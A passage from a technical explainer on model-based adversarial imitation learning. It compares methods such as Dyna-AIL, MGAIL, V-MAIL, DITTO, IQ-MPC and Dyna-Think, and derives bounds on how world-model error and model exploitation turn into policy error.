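$$\sum_{(s,a,s')\in B}\tfrac12\,\big\|f(s,a)-(s'-s)\big\|^2.$$
6. Run the policy inside the model to produce simulated trajectories, $\tau_j$. Each next state is $s+f(s,a)$.
7. Update the policy again with the formula from step 4, using $\tau_j$ in place of $\tau_i$.

The model in step 5 predicts the change in the state instead of the whole next state. If a car is 1.20 metres from the edge of the lane and drifts to 1.23 metres, the target is 0.03. A network that had to output 1.23 would first have to learn to reproduce the 1.20 in its input, even though only the 0.03 depends on the steering.

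Steps 4 and 7 apply the same update rule to different data, as Dyna-Q does with its table. Each round makes 50 small updates to the policy from real trajectories and 50 from simulated ones. The best share of simulated data depends on the size of the model's errors, but Saxena and colleagues kept the ratio fixed because they had no direct measure of how good the simulated trajectories were.

The discriminator trains only in step 3, on real steps and demonstrations, but in step 7 it scores simulated steps. If it also trained on simulated steps, it could learn to recognise the model's typical errors, such as a car that slides sideways too smoothly, and the policy would get a poor reward however well it drove. The drawback of leaving them out is that the discriminator has to score states unlike any it has trained on. When the model predicts an impossible state, the score is close to arbitrary,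 and if it happens to be favourable, step 7 pushes the policy towards that state.

### What the tests of Dyna-AIL found

Saxena and colleagues tested Dyna-AIL on CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the running HalfCheetah. Each task had 50 demonstrations of 1,000 steps. They compared Dyna-AIL with MGAIL, which also learns a model but takes every state from the real environment. Both methods updated the policy in the same way, so the main difference was Dyna-AIL's use of simulated rollouts.

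Dyna-AIL, using ten-step simulated rollouts, learned from fewer real trajectories than MGAIL on all three tasks. The paper shows this in learning curves but gives no figure for the saving. Scores on Hopper also varied widely. The tests could not show whether Dyna-AIL needs fewer demonstrations, because both methods had the same 50, and Ho and Ermon's GAIL had already learned Hopper well from four.

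A second test compared simulated rollouts of 5, 10 and 50 steps. HalfCheetah learned steadily at all three lengths, but Hopper's learning became more erratic at 50. Saxena and colleagues attribute this to Hopper's greater complexity and larger state space, which their model could not represent well. The claim about state space is doubtful, since in the standard versions of these tasks Hopper's state contains 11 numbers and HalfCheetah's contains 17. A likelier reason is that Hopper balances on one foot, while HalfCheetah is much harder to topple. A small error in where Hopper's foot lands can change whether it stays up, and the rest of a 50-step rollout may then be wrong.

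In another test, Hopper's scores varied less when the policy was trained with TRPO, which limits how much each update can change the policy. That version also stopped using the model's derivatives to update the policy, so it is unclear which of the two changes helped.

### Which part learns from which data

Four other methods divide the data differently. *End-to-End Differentiable Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Baram, Anschel and colleagues, 2017) develops the same group's 2016 method into MGAIL, which uses the model only to calculate how the policy should change. For tasks that the learner sees through a camera, *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (Rafailov, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces V-MAIL, which trains the policy entirely inside the model. *DITTO* (DeMoss, Duckworth and colleagues, 2023) trains the policy without any real interaction. *Reward-free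 World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (Li, Huang and Su, 2024) presents IQ-MPC, which has no discriminator and no separate reward model.

| Method | The model learns from | The reward comes from | The policy learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna-AIL | The learner's real steps | A discriminator trained on real learner steps and demonstrations | Real and simulated steps |
| MGAIL | The learner's real steps | A discriminator trained on real learner steps and demonstrations | Real steps, with derivatives from the model |
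| V-MAIL | The learner's real steps and demonstrations | A discriminator trained on simulated learner steps and demonstrations | Simulated steps |
| DITTO | Recorded episodes | The similarity of simulated states to the expert's | Simulated steps |
| IQ-MPC | The learner's real steps and demonstrations | A value function trained on both | Both, with the later states of each short sequence predicted by the model |

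The results from 2017 to 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, because newer systems use stronger models and policies. The choices in the table are still current.

### Derivatives through the model

GAIL treats the states in a recorded trajectory as fixed, so it has to estimate from many trials how an early action affects later scores. MGAIL calculates the effect with derivatives. The calculation needs every link from the policy to the score to have a derivative, and a random choice of action has none. MGAIL therefore writes the action as

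$$a_t=\mu_\theta(s_t)+\sigma_\theta(s_t)\,\xi_t,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, $\mu_\theta$ is the average action, $\sigma_\theta$ is the spread around it and $\xi_t$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. Once $\xi_t$ has a value, the action changes smoothly with $\theta$. For tasks with a few separate actions, such as left and right, MGAIL uses a smooth approximation to the choice.

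The real environment is the other missing link, because it returns a next state without showing how that state depends on the action. As Saxena and colleagues explain, MGAIL writes the observed state as the model's prediction plus a correction:

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)+\nu_t,\qquad \nu_t=s^{\text{obs}}_{t+1}-f(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $f$ is the model's prediction of the whole next state. Suppose the model predicts a position 0.30 metres right of the lane's centre and the car ends up at 0.35. The correction $\nu_t$ is then 0.05, and adding it to the prediction gives the real position, so the discriminator scores a state that occurred. MGAIL treats $\nu_t$ as a constant when it takes derivatives, so the derivative of position with respect to steering comes entirely from $f$.

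The algorithm then works backwards from the end of the trajectory. Let $J$ be the discounted sum of the discriminator's outputs from the current step onwards, which the policy should reduce. For a sampled trajectory,

$$J_s=D_s+D_a\pi_s+\gamma J'_{s'}\big(f_s+f_a\pi_s\big),$$
$$J_\theta=D_a\pi_\theta+\gamma\big(J'_{s'}f_a\pi_\theta+J'_\theta\big).$$

A subscript marks a derivative and a prime marks the next step. The term $f_s+f_a\pi_s$ measures how a change in the current state changes the next one, both directly and through the policy's response. $J_\theta$ adds up the effect of the policy's parameters on this step's score and all later ones. So if an early steering error later takes the car to the edge of the road, the update changes how the policy steers at the point where the error began.

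With this arrangement, errors in predicted positions cannot accumulate, because every step starts from a real state, but errors in the derivatives remain. If one degree of steering moves the car by 5 centimetres and the model's derivative gives 4, the calculated effect is 20% too small. The algorithm multiplies such derivatives together over many steps, which can make the error much larger. In their 2016 version, Baram and colleagues warned that an inaccurate model produces noisy gradients and slows learning.

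They also advised making the discriminator about twice as large as the policy network and training the policy about three times as fast as the discriminator or the model. Adding noise to the expert's data helped when there were few demonstrations, because otherwise the discriminator could always tell the learner from the expert. For MGAIL, Baram and colleagues improved the model by processing the state and action in separate networks before combining them, and by giving it a memory of earlier states. Dyna-AIL copied both changes.

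MGAIL's reported scores cannot establish that it needs less demonstration data than GAIL, because its demonstrations appear to have been much longer. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MGAIL scored 4,645 with four demonstrations, while GAIL scored 4,133 with 25. On HalfCheetah, MGAIL scored 4,892 with four, and GAIL scored 4,840 with 25. Baram and colleagues took GAIL's scores from Ho and Ermon, whose demonstrations had about 50 state-action pairs each, while MGAIL's had 1,000 steps. By those descriptions, MGAIL's four demonstrations contained 4,000 pairs and GAIL's 25 contained about 1,250. Baram and colleagues also claim that MGAIL needs fewer interactions with the environment, but their main results are final scores and do not include a count of real steps.

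A team that already has an accurate, differentiable simulator can use MGAIL's method without learning a model. *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2022) did this with a driving simulator. The derivatives are then correct for the simulator, but the simulator may not closely match real traffic.

### Practising on compressed images

A camera image contains thousands of numbers, most of which have little to do with the task. V-MAIL compresses the images seen so far into a *latent state*, a much shorter list of numbers, and learns to predict how that list changes. The training objective for this world model is

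$$\max\;\mathbb E\sum_t\Big[\log p(x_t\mid z_t)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t\mid x_t,z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,\big\|\,\hat T(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big)\Big].$$

In this formula, $x_t$ is the image and $z_t$ is the latent state. The first term rewards a latent state from which the network can reconstruct the image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, to compare two estimates of the latent state. The encoder $q$ makes one estimate after receiving the new image, and the dynamics model $\hat T$ makes the other without it. Training brings the dynamics model's prediction close to the encoder's estimate.

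In each round, V-MAIL runs the policy for one real episode and trains the world model on both the learner's episodes and the demonstrations. It then converts the demonstrations into latent states and generates simulated rollouts from the current policy. The discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the rollouts. V-MAIL updates the policy using only simulated steps, taking derivatives through the model as in MGAIL.

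Rafailov and colleagues chose this arrangement because adversarial training needs data from the current policy at every update. GAIL must collect this data in the real environment. Some later methods reuse old episodes from earlier policies, but then the discriminator no longer compares the expert with the current learner. A learned model can generate as many rollouts from the current policy as training requires.

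The discriminator in V-MAIL compares latent states encoded from real images with latent states predicted by the model. If the two differ consistently, the discriminator can tell them apart even when the behaviour is the same. Dyna-AIL avoids this problem by training its discriminator on real steps. V-MAIL's KL term reduces the risk by making the predicted and encoded states more alike, but it cannot remove the risk where the model is poor.

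Rafailov and colleagues tested V-MAIL on five tasks with images and ten demonstrations. After about 200,000 real steps, it came close to the expert on Car Racing, a driving game with a new random track in each episode. It solved D'Claw, in which a robot hand turns an object, in fewer than 100,000. It struggled on a harder task, rotating two balls in a hand, but was the only method with any success. The comparison methods, DAC and SQIL, learn no model and reuse old data. They were ahead of V-MAIL at first on the Cheetah and Walker tasks but then became unstable, so V-MAIL's main advantage there was steadier training and a better final score.

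To isolate the value of simulated practice, the researchers also trained the same world model but used it only to compress images, and practised on real steps. This version was more stable than learning directly from pixels but used real steps about 30% less efficiently than full V-MAIL, a figure based on three runs of a single task. The result still shows that some of the benefit of a world model for images comes from compression, so a comparison with a learner that works from raw pixels overstates the value of simulated rollouts.

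V-MAIL's evidence on demonstrations is more favourable than MGAIL's. With one demonstration on Cheetah and five on Walker, V-MAIL did only slightly worse than with ten. With one demonstration on Walker, it fell short of the expert but still finished ahead of DAC and SQIL with ten. Both of those methods had practised in the real environment, which makes this the right kind of comparison for a claim about demonstrations, but they had collapsed during training, so their final scores are a low standard. On Car Racing, the SQIL paper reported expert-level driving from 20 demonstrations, twice as many as V-MAIL used, but the two papers' training setups may differ in other ways.

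The clearest data saving came from using one model for several tasks. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model while a simulated walker learned to stand and to run, then gave V-MAIL ten demonstrations of walking and no further real interaction. The policy trained in the model reached 92.7% of the expert's score, compared with 26.8% for behavioural cloning and 98.2% for V-MAIL with real practice on walking. In a similar test with the robot hand, the model had seen a three-pronged object turn in both directions and a four-pronged one turn anticlockwise. The new task was to turn the four-pronged object clockwise. The policy trained in the model scored 97.9%, compared with 8.3% for cloning and 102.3% for V-MAIL with real practice. The first tasks still required real interaction, so the saving grows with the number of later tasks that share the model.

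### Learning without further interaction

DITTO trains the world model first and then leaves it unchanged. The policy starts from a randomly chosen moment in a demonstration, acts for 15 steps inside the model, and earns more reward the closer it stays to the expert's latent state at the same step:

$$r_t=\frac{z_t^E\cdot z_t^\pi}{\max\big(\|z_t^E\|,\|z_t^\pi\|\big)^2}.$$

Here $z_t^E$ and $z_t^\pi$ are the latent states of the expert and the learner, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The reward is 1 when the two states are identical. For the two-number states $(1,0)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$, both of length 1, the reward is 0.8.

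DITTO needs no discriminator, which removes one source of instability. A discriminator is still trained to distinguish the learner from the expert after the two match, and its reward changes throughout training. DITTO's reward is fixed once the world model is trained. DeMoss and colleagues originally compared each learner state with the nearest expert state anywhere in the demonstrations, but that search required a lot of computation, so they compared states at the same step instead. Matching by step can penalise good behaviour if chance events send the learner and the expert along different paths, although they have limited time to diverge in 15 steps.

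In tests on five Atari games, with between 4 and 1,000 expert episodes, DITTO reportedly matched or exceeded the expert's average in every game. In Ms. Pac-Man and Q*bert, most of the methods, including some that did not train in a learned model, also reached the expert's level with only four episodes. Those two games therefore provide little evidence about whether training in a model reduces the number of demonstrations needed.

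DITTO's policy needed no new steps in the games, but the world model had already learned from 1,000 episodes that a pre-trained policy had played. Those episodes need not come from an expert. Episodes from a much lower-scoring player produced world models that worked about as well, probably because both players had visited similar parts of the games. A team with logs of ordinary operation could therefore train the model on them and use the expert only for a few demonstrations. But because the learner never returns to the real game during training, no new data can correct a wrong prediction that the policy has come to rely on.

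*Enhancing Policy Learning with World-Action Model* (Han and Yilmaz, 2026) applied a more recent version of this approach to a simulated robot arm in CALVIN, a benchmark of tabletop tasks such as opening a drawer. The researchers trained a world model on six hours (about 500,000 steps) of recordings of people operating the arm without a set task. They also trained it to infer the action from two successive images, which favours latent states that preserve what the arm can affect. They then cloned a policy from 50 demonstrations per task and improved it for 800 rounds inside the frozen model, using 50 parallel simulated rollouts per round. A penalty for departing from the cloned actions helped the policy keep what it had learned from the demonstrations.

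Average success on eight tasks rose from 61.7% after cloning to 92.8% after simulated practice. (The paper's abstract gives 71.2% for cloning, but the individual task results in its table average 61.7%.) Han and Yilmaz compare the 92.8% with 79.8% for DiWA, an earlier system that used the same procedure with a different world model. But the DiWA scores in their table average 83.7%, which reduces the advantage from 13 percentage points to about 9.

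According to the same table, a learner without simulated practice needed about 2.5 million real steps over the eight tasks to match DiWA's level of success, even with a world model to compress its images. The offline methods used the 500,000 recorded steps instead, but they needed more than demonstrations for their reward. It depended on classifiers that recognised when a task was complete, and the researchers produced the labels for these classifiers by replaying the expert's actions in the CALVIN simulator. On a physical robot, someone would have to supply that information in another way.

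### Removing the separate reward model

IQ-MPC obtains its reward from a value function $Q(z,a)$, which estimates the total future reward of taking action $a$ in latent state $z$. If $V(z')$ is the value of the next state, the reward for the current step must be the difference:

$$r(z,a)=Q(z,a)-\gamma V(z').$$

The reward is $Q-\gamma V$, where $V$ is the average of $Q$ over the policy's actions plus a small bonus for randomness. For example, if $Q=10$, $V=9.5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the reward is $10-9.405=0.595$. Because the reward is computed from $Q$, training $Q$ also trains the reward, and the algorithm doesn't need a discriminator or a separate reward network.

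For a single step, the loss for $Q$ is

$$-\mathbb E_E\big[Q-\gamma V'\big]+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\big[V(z_0)\big]+\frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb E_B\big[(Q-\gamma V')^2\big].$$

Lowering the first term raises the reward of the expert's steps, and lowering the second reduces the value of the starting state $z_0$. That value equals the learner's average reward because the values of all later states cancel. Together, these two terms compare the expert's reward with the learner's, much as MB-AIL's reward update does. The third term, over all the real data $B$, keeps the rewards small, and $\alpha$ controls its strength.

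The encoder, model and value function train together on short sequences from the demonstrations and the learner's real episodes. The model starts from the first real state of a sequence, uses the recorded actions to predict the next three latent states, and learns to bring these predictions close to the latent states of the real observations. The value function and policy also train on the predicted states, so they adapt to some of the model's errors, but the algorithm doesn't generate long simulated episodes for them.

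IQ-MPC uses simulated rollouts for another purpose, to plan each action. Before each real action, a planner considers 512 three-step action sequences, 24 of them proposed by the policy. It scores each sequence by adding its total reward in the model to the value of the final state. It then concentrates its next proposals around the best 64, repeats the process six times, and takes the first action of the resulting sequence. A wrong prediction can still cause a bad action, but the next plan starts from a new observation of the real environment.

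Li, Huang and Su tested IQ-MPC on a simulated hand with 39 muscle controls, using 100 demonstrations of 100 steps for each task. It turned a key in 87% of trials, held an object in 96% and twirled a pen in 73%. The best results from three methods without a model were 72%, 13% and 0% on the same tasks. IQ-Learn, one of the three, trains its value function with nearly the same objective as IQ-MPC, but scored 72% on the key and zero on the other two tasks. The learned model and planning therefore probably account for most of the gain, although the networks also differed.

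With fewer demonstrations, IQ-MPC needed more real practice, but it still reached expert level with 10 on a hopping task and 5 on holding an object. With 5 demonstrations, hopping became unstable. The other methods had failed at holding an object even with 100 demonstrations, which suggests that their difficulty was learning to control the hand rather than a shortage of examples. IQ-MPC also took longer to train than the methods without a model, which is a disadvantage when real steps are easy to collect.

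### Agents built on language models

Researchers have also used Dyna-style training for programs that act through text. Here, a state may be a written description of a computer screen, and an action may be a click or a typed command. In early work from 2018, dialogue systems learned to book cinema tickets partly by practising with a learned model of the user. *Dyna-Mind* (2025) describes agents that learn to simulate from experience, and *Dyna-Think* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses a single language model as both the policy and the world model.

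Dyna-Think starts with imitation, using as its expert DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. GPT-4o shortened R1's written reasoning to the part behind the chosen action and a prediction of that action's outcome, such as what should appear after a certain command. The learner, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, then trained on the shortened records.

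This learner solved 22.6% of 174 test tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Training on the same successful runs with R1's complete reasoning gave 20.9%, and training on the actions without the reasoning gave 17.1%. The learner trained on shortened records also wrote about half as much text as the one trained on complete records. Yu and colleagues conclude that predicting outcomes is the central part of R1's reasoning. The results fit that view but do not prove it, because no learner was trained on reasoning with only the predictions removed.

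In the second stage, the learner made 116 real runs, of which 35 succeeded. Yu and colleagues compared several ways of using them. The simplest trained the policy on the 35 successes. A conventional Dyna method trained a separate language model to predict the next screen, let the policy practise with it, and kept the simulated runs that GPT-4o judged successful. This raised the number of training runs for the policy from 35 to 94. Their own method used all 116 real runs, and no simulated ones, to train the learner to predict either the next screen or a critique that GPT-4o had written of its earlier prediction after seeing what happened. It then trained the same learner on the 35 successes.

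| Training | OSWorld | WindowsAgentArena |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.6% | 26.9% |
| With 35 successful real runs | 23.2% | 28.4% |
| With simulated runs from a separate model | 24.1% | 20.9% |
| With next-screen prediction in the same model | 25.9% | 34.9% |
| With critiques in the same model | 26.6% | 32.8% |

On OSWorld, training with critiques gained 4 percentage points over imitation alone, more than the variation among the three test runs (standard deviations of 1 to 2 points). Adding simulated runs gained only 1.5 points, which is within that variation. On WindowsAgentArena, which uses an operating system that did not appear in training, adding simulated runs lowered success by 6 percentage points compared with imitation alone, while learning to predict the next screen raised it by 8. Both methods used the same real runs. The simulated runs could include screens that no computer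 would show and failures that GPT-4o counted as successes, and the policy trained on both.

The learner also used the 81 failed runs to learn to predict outcomes, since a failed run still shows what each click did. As with the bug-fixing agents, however, the records of success were information that pure imitation does not provide. GPT-4o judged 38.9% of the learner's predictions correct after imitation and 55.7% after training with critiques, so even the better version was often wrong.

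Yu and colleagues then collected 703 more runs on tasks GPT-4o invented, and used them only to train the learner's predictions. As they added runs, the share of test tasks the learner solved at least once in three attempts rose steadily, but its average success rate did not improve substantially because it could not solve the newly solved ones consistently.

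## Calculating how model error becomes policy error

A model that predicts single steps almost perfectly can still give a very inaccurate estimate of a policy's performance over a whole episode, because each prediction starts from the one before. This error depends on the horizon and on which states and actions the model predicts badly. For an imitation learner, calculating it also helps distinguish the policy mistakes that training on simulated rollouts can correct from those that the rollouts cannot reveal.

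### The error of a single prediction

The *total variation distance* measures how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions $P$ and $Q$, it is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, which equals half the sum of their differences over individual outcomes:

$$D_{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

Suppose a steering action keeps a car in the middle of the lane 70% of the time and lets it drift right 20% of the time and left 10%. If the model predicts 80%, 15% and 5%, the total variation distance is $\tfrac12(0.10+0.05+0.05)=0.10$. This distance ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common.

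If a quantity always lies between $-F$ and $F$, its averages under $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most $2F\,D_{TV}(P,Q)$. In the worst case, going from $P$ to $Q$ moves a share $D_{TV}(P,Q)$ of the probability from outcomes where the quantity is $F$ to outcomes where it is $-F$.

In physical systems, total variation can penalise a small prediction error as heavily as a large one. If a car always ends up exactly 0.31 metres right of centre and the model always predicts 0.30, the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the model had predicted 30 metres. A model that predicts a spread of positions does better, but a small distance is still hard to achieve.

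### The simulation bound

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved the first version of the *simulation lemma* in 2002, according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The lemma bounds the difference between a policy's total reward in a model and in reality. Chen, Wang and colleagues prove a version suited to imitation learning in *Beyond Conservatism* (2026). Their version assumes that the task's hidden reward lies between $-R$ and $R$ at each step.

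Let $V(s)$ be the expected discounted total reward of a policy $\pi$ that starts from state $s$ in the real environment, and $\hat V(s)$ the same total in the model. $P$ and $\hat P$ are the real and predicted distributions of the next state $s'$. The derivation has four steps:

1. Each total equals the immediate reward $r$ plus the discounted total from the next state:
$$V(s)=r+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{P}[V(s')],\qquad \hat V(s)=r+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\hat P}[\hat V(s')].$$
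2. Subtract one from the other, then add and subtract $\gamma\,\mathbb E_P[\hat V(s')]$:
$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\Big(\mathbb E_P[\hat V(s')]-\mathbb E_{\hat P}[\hat V(s')]\Big)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_P\big[V(s')-\hat V(s')\big].$$
3. The first part comes from one wrong prediction. Since $\hat V$ lies between $-R/(1-\gamma)$ and $R/(1-\gamma)$, this part is at most $\gamma\cdot\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,e(s)$, where $e(s)$ is the total variation distance between $P$ and $\hat P$, averaged over the policy's actions in $s$.
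4. The second part is the original gap again, one real step later and multiplied by $\gamma$. Repeating steps 2 and 3 for every later state adds up the errors along the real trajectory:
$$|V-\hat V|\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E[e(s_t)]\;=\;\frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average one-step error, with weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ on step $t$ so that the weights add up to 1. The *effective horizon*, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps that matter. It appears twice because a wrong prediction can affect all the reward that follows and because a new error can occur at every step.

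With $\gamma=0.99$, the effective horizon is 100 steps. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, an average error of 0.001 allows a gap of up to $2\times0.99\times0.001/0.01^2=19.8$. Total reward lies between −100 and 100, so the gap can never exceed 200. The bound reaches 200 at an average error of about 0.01 and is uninformative for larger errors.

### How pessimistic the bound is

The older form of the lemma uses $\delta$, the worst error at any state and action, instead of the average error. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that this form overcounts because it assumes the model can misplace a further share $\delta$ of the probability at every step. With $\delta=0.01$, the misplaced share would reach 150% after 150 steps, which is impossible.

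Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the real and predicted distributions. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the overlap, so after 150 steps at least $0.99^{150}$, or 22%, remains. For rewards between 0 and 1 that the model knows exactly, this gives

$$|V-\hat V|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

For rewards between −1 and 1, the limit doubles. The table compares the two bounds at $\gamma=0.99$, where the largest possible gap is 200.

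| Worst one-step error | Older bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.98 | 1.96 |
| 0.001 | 19.8 | 18.0 |
| 0.01 | 198 | 99.5 |
| 0.1 | 1,980 | 182 |

Lobel and Parr also construct a case that reaches their bound, so no general bound based on the worst error can be lower. In this case, the real environment stays in a good state forever, but the model has a probability $\delta$ at each step of moving to a bad state and staying there.

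The improvement is small for accurate models, and it requires a limit on the error everywhere, not just on average. Without that limit, Chen and colleagues' bound can be exact. Suppose that a policy begins each episode by driving across gravel, and the car earns 1 on this first step. The model predicts that the car then reaches the road, where it earns 1 at every step. In reality it slides into a ditch and earns −1 at every later step. All the model's other predictions are perfect. The first step has a weight of $1-\gamma=0.01$, so the average error is 0.01. But the model predicts a discounted total of 100, while the real total is $1-99=-98$. The gap is 198, which equals the bound.

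We can therefore learn little about a policy from the model's average accuracy unless we also check where the errors occur. Most errors do much less harm than this one. If the model were equally wrong about a harmless swerve from which the car soon recovered, the average error would be the same, but the totals would hardly differ.

### Two parts of the imitation gap

Chen and colleagues split the imitation gap, $V_E-V_\pi$, by inserting the learner's total in the model, $\hat V_\pi$:

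$$V_E-V_\pi=\big(V_E-\hat V_\pi\big)+\big(\hat V_\pi-V_\pi\big).$$

The first bracket compares the expert in reality with the learner in the model, and depends on how closely their state-action distributions match. The simulation bound limits the second. Together they give

$$V_E-V_\pi\;\le\;\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}(\rho_E,\hat\rho_\pi)+\frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\rho_E$ is the expert's real state-action distribution and $\hat\rho_\pi$ is the learner's distribution in the model, both scaled to add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues had proved a similar result for V-MAIL, using the model's worst error instead of its average error on real visits. Their constants are about half as large, as they should be if rewards run from 0 to $R$.

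Training the policy in the learned model can reduce the first term but cannot reveal the second, because the model's rollouts contain no evidence of its mistakes.

The gravel example shows how far apart the terms can be. Suppose the expert drives around the gravel and reaches the same point on the road in one step, while the learner crosses the gravel and then acts exactly as the expert does. In the model, the two differ only in the first action, which has 1% of the weight. Their mismatch is therefore 0.01, and the first term is at most 2 points out of 200. A discriminator could barely distinguish the learner from the expert in the model, but in the real environment the learner scores 198 points lower.

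The error $\varepsilon$ is an average over the states the learner actually visits, so nobody can measure it from old recordings alone. Park and Yang (2022), in *Model-based Offline Imitation Learning with Non-expert Data*, analysed a learner that trains its model on recordings of mostly non-expert behaviour and never returns to the environment. Their bound multiplies the model's error on the recordings by a coverage factor $C$, the largest ratio between how often some policy could visit a state-action pair and how often the recordings contain it. If a pair makes up one in 10,000 of the recorded steps and a policy could spend a tenth of its time on it, $C$ is at least 1,000. If the recordings contain no gravel, $C$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, even if the model fits every recorded step perfectly.

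Park and Yang also show how this arrangement could reduce the need for expert demonstrations. In their bound, demonstrations affect only the term that grows linearly with the effective horizon. The term that grows with its square depends on the model, which can learn from anyone's driving. A large set of poor recordings can therefore make up for a shortage of expert ones, if it covers the right places. Their method beat cloning on all their simulated control tasks when demonstrations were scarce. But cloning did not use the extra recordings, so the comparison is stronger evidence for using non-expert data than for any particular way of training the policy.

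### How selection turns errors into exploitation

The bounds so far apply to a policy chosen in advance. But training selects policies that score well in the model, and some policies score well only because the model is wrong. This is called *model exploitation*, and it can happen even if the model's errors don't favour any particular action on average.

Suppose that a learner can choose among 20 actions, each of which succeeds half the time. The model's data include four attempts at each, and the model predicts the success rate that it observed. The chance that a particular action succeeded all four times is $1/16$. The chance that at least one of the 20 did so is

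$$1-\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^{20}\approx 72\%.$$

In most such cases, at least one action never fails in the model. The learner picks it with a predicted success rate of 100%, but it actually succeeds half the time. Even a million simulated attempts would give the same wrong success rate. More real attempts reduce the error, but slowly. With 16 real attempts per action, it is very unlikely that any action succeeds every time, but the chance that at least one succeeds 12 or more times is still over 50%.

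The bounds show the same effect. As Lobel and Parr explain, the best policy in the model can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the simulation gap, because the model may underestimate the value of the best real policy and overestimate the value of the policy chosen instead. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards between −1 and 1 and a maximum model error of 0.001, this shortfall can reach 36 points.

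*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if there are two policies where one earns more in the real environment but the other earns more in the model. The paper proves that such a pair almost always exists when the learner can adjust its action probabilities continuously. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies in the same order as the real environment, and cases where every policy earns the same. The result still holds when the choice is restricted to nearly optimal policies. The proof covers finite sets of states and actions, and it shows only that a reversed pair exists, so the reversal may be tiny and training may never find it.

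Large reversals are easier to rule out. Take rewards between 0 and 1, and call a reversal serious if the model and reality each prefer their own policy by more than $\eta$. The paper proves that no serious reversal can occur if the effective horizon is at most

$$\frac{(1+\eta)+\sqrt{(1-\eta)^2+4\eta/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\eta=1$ and a worst error of 0.001, this safe horizon is about 33 steps. Cutting the error tenfold extends it to 101. The safe horizon grows roughly with the inverse square root of the worst error, so the data needed for planning rises quickly as the horizon gets longer.

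### Exploitation in practice

The clearest measurements come from reinforcement learning. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy to control a team of five heroes in a battle game. The policy trained only in a learned model, in simulated episodes of 1,400 steps, and Kieto tested it in real games against a fixed opponent. In early runs the policy improved until it won about 30 of 60 real games on its stronger side, then fell to between zero and eight wins within four to six updates. This happened repeatedly, and lowering the learning rate did not prevent it.

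None of Kieto's measurements inside the model reliably predicted a collapse. During one collapse, the correlation between reward in the model and real wins was only 0.23, but real kills and deaths fell almost in step with real wins. The policy was learning to avoid fights because the model gave too much reward for safe play.

The model predicted the right number of falling towers on its training data, but on 100 games played by the final policy, it predicted 1.79 times as many as actually fell. A version also trained on the policy's recent games came within 16% of the real number. Using this version to train the policy, with the training method unchanged, raised the real win rate by 9.2 percentage points.

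Models trained on demonstrations can overestimate a policy's success because good demonstrations contain few failures. *GroundedDream* (2026) compares success rates for several versions of a robot policy inside learned models and in a conventional simulator. Two of the models consistently overestimated success, especially for the weaker versions. An imitation learner is weakest at the start of training, when accurate feedback about which actions fail is most important.

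Language models used as simulators can make stranger errors. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes a text game in which an agent tried to dance in a closet. The learned model's output stated that dancing was impossible there but still awarded ten points, and the agent tried singing next. The paper gives this as an illustration and does not estimate how often such errors occur.

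Exploitation does not always do measurable harm. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports little difference between predicted and actual rewards on Acrobot Swingup, where a jointed pendulum must swing upright. The comparison covered three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that the likely reasons are a short prediction horizon and replanning at every real step. Both give errors less time to build up, but a result from one simple task does not show how well they work on other tasks.

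### Whether copying an expert limits exploitation

An imitation learner earns reward for resembling the expert, so it has less to gain from strange behaviour that succeeds only in the model. If a policy's state-action distribution in the model exactly matches the expert's, the policy has copied the expert and will behave like the expert in the real environment, however wrong the model is.

A wrong model can make that exact match impossible. Suppose the model underestimates the effect of steering by 20%. The expert follows a bend with the wheel at 5 degrees. In the model, that angle lets the car drift outwards, and staying in the middle of the road takes 6.25 degrees. The learner can match the expert's steering or position, but not both. With few demonstrations, a discriminator may barely detect the extra 1.25 degrees but easily detect a car at the edge of the road. Training will therefore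 tend to favour 6.25 degrees, which turns the real car too sharply.

A near match does not give this protection, as the gravel example shows. Training the policy to match the expert directly affects only the first part of the imitation gap. Park and Yang trained their policy this way and still expected it to exploit the model, so they added a penalty for uncertain predictions.

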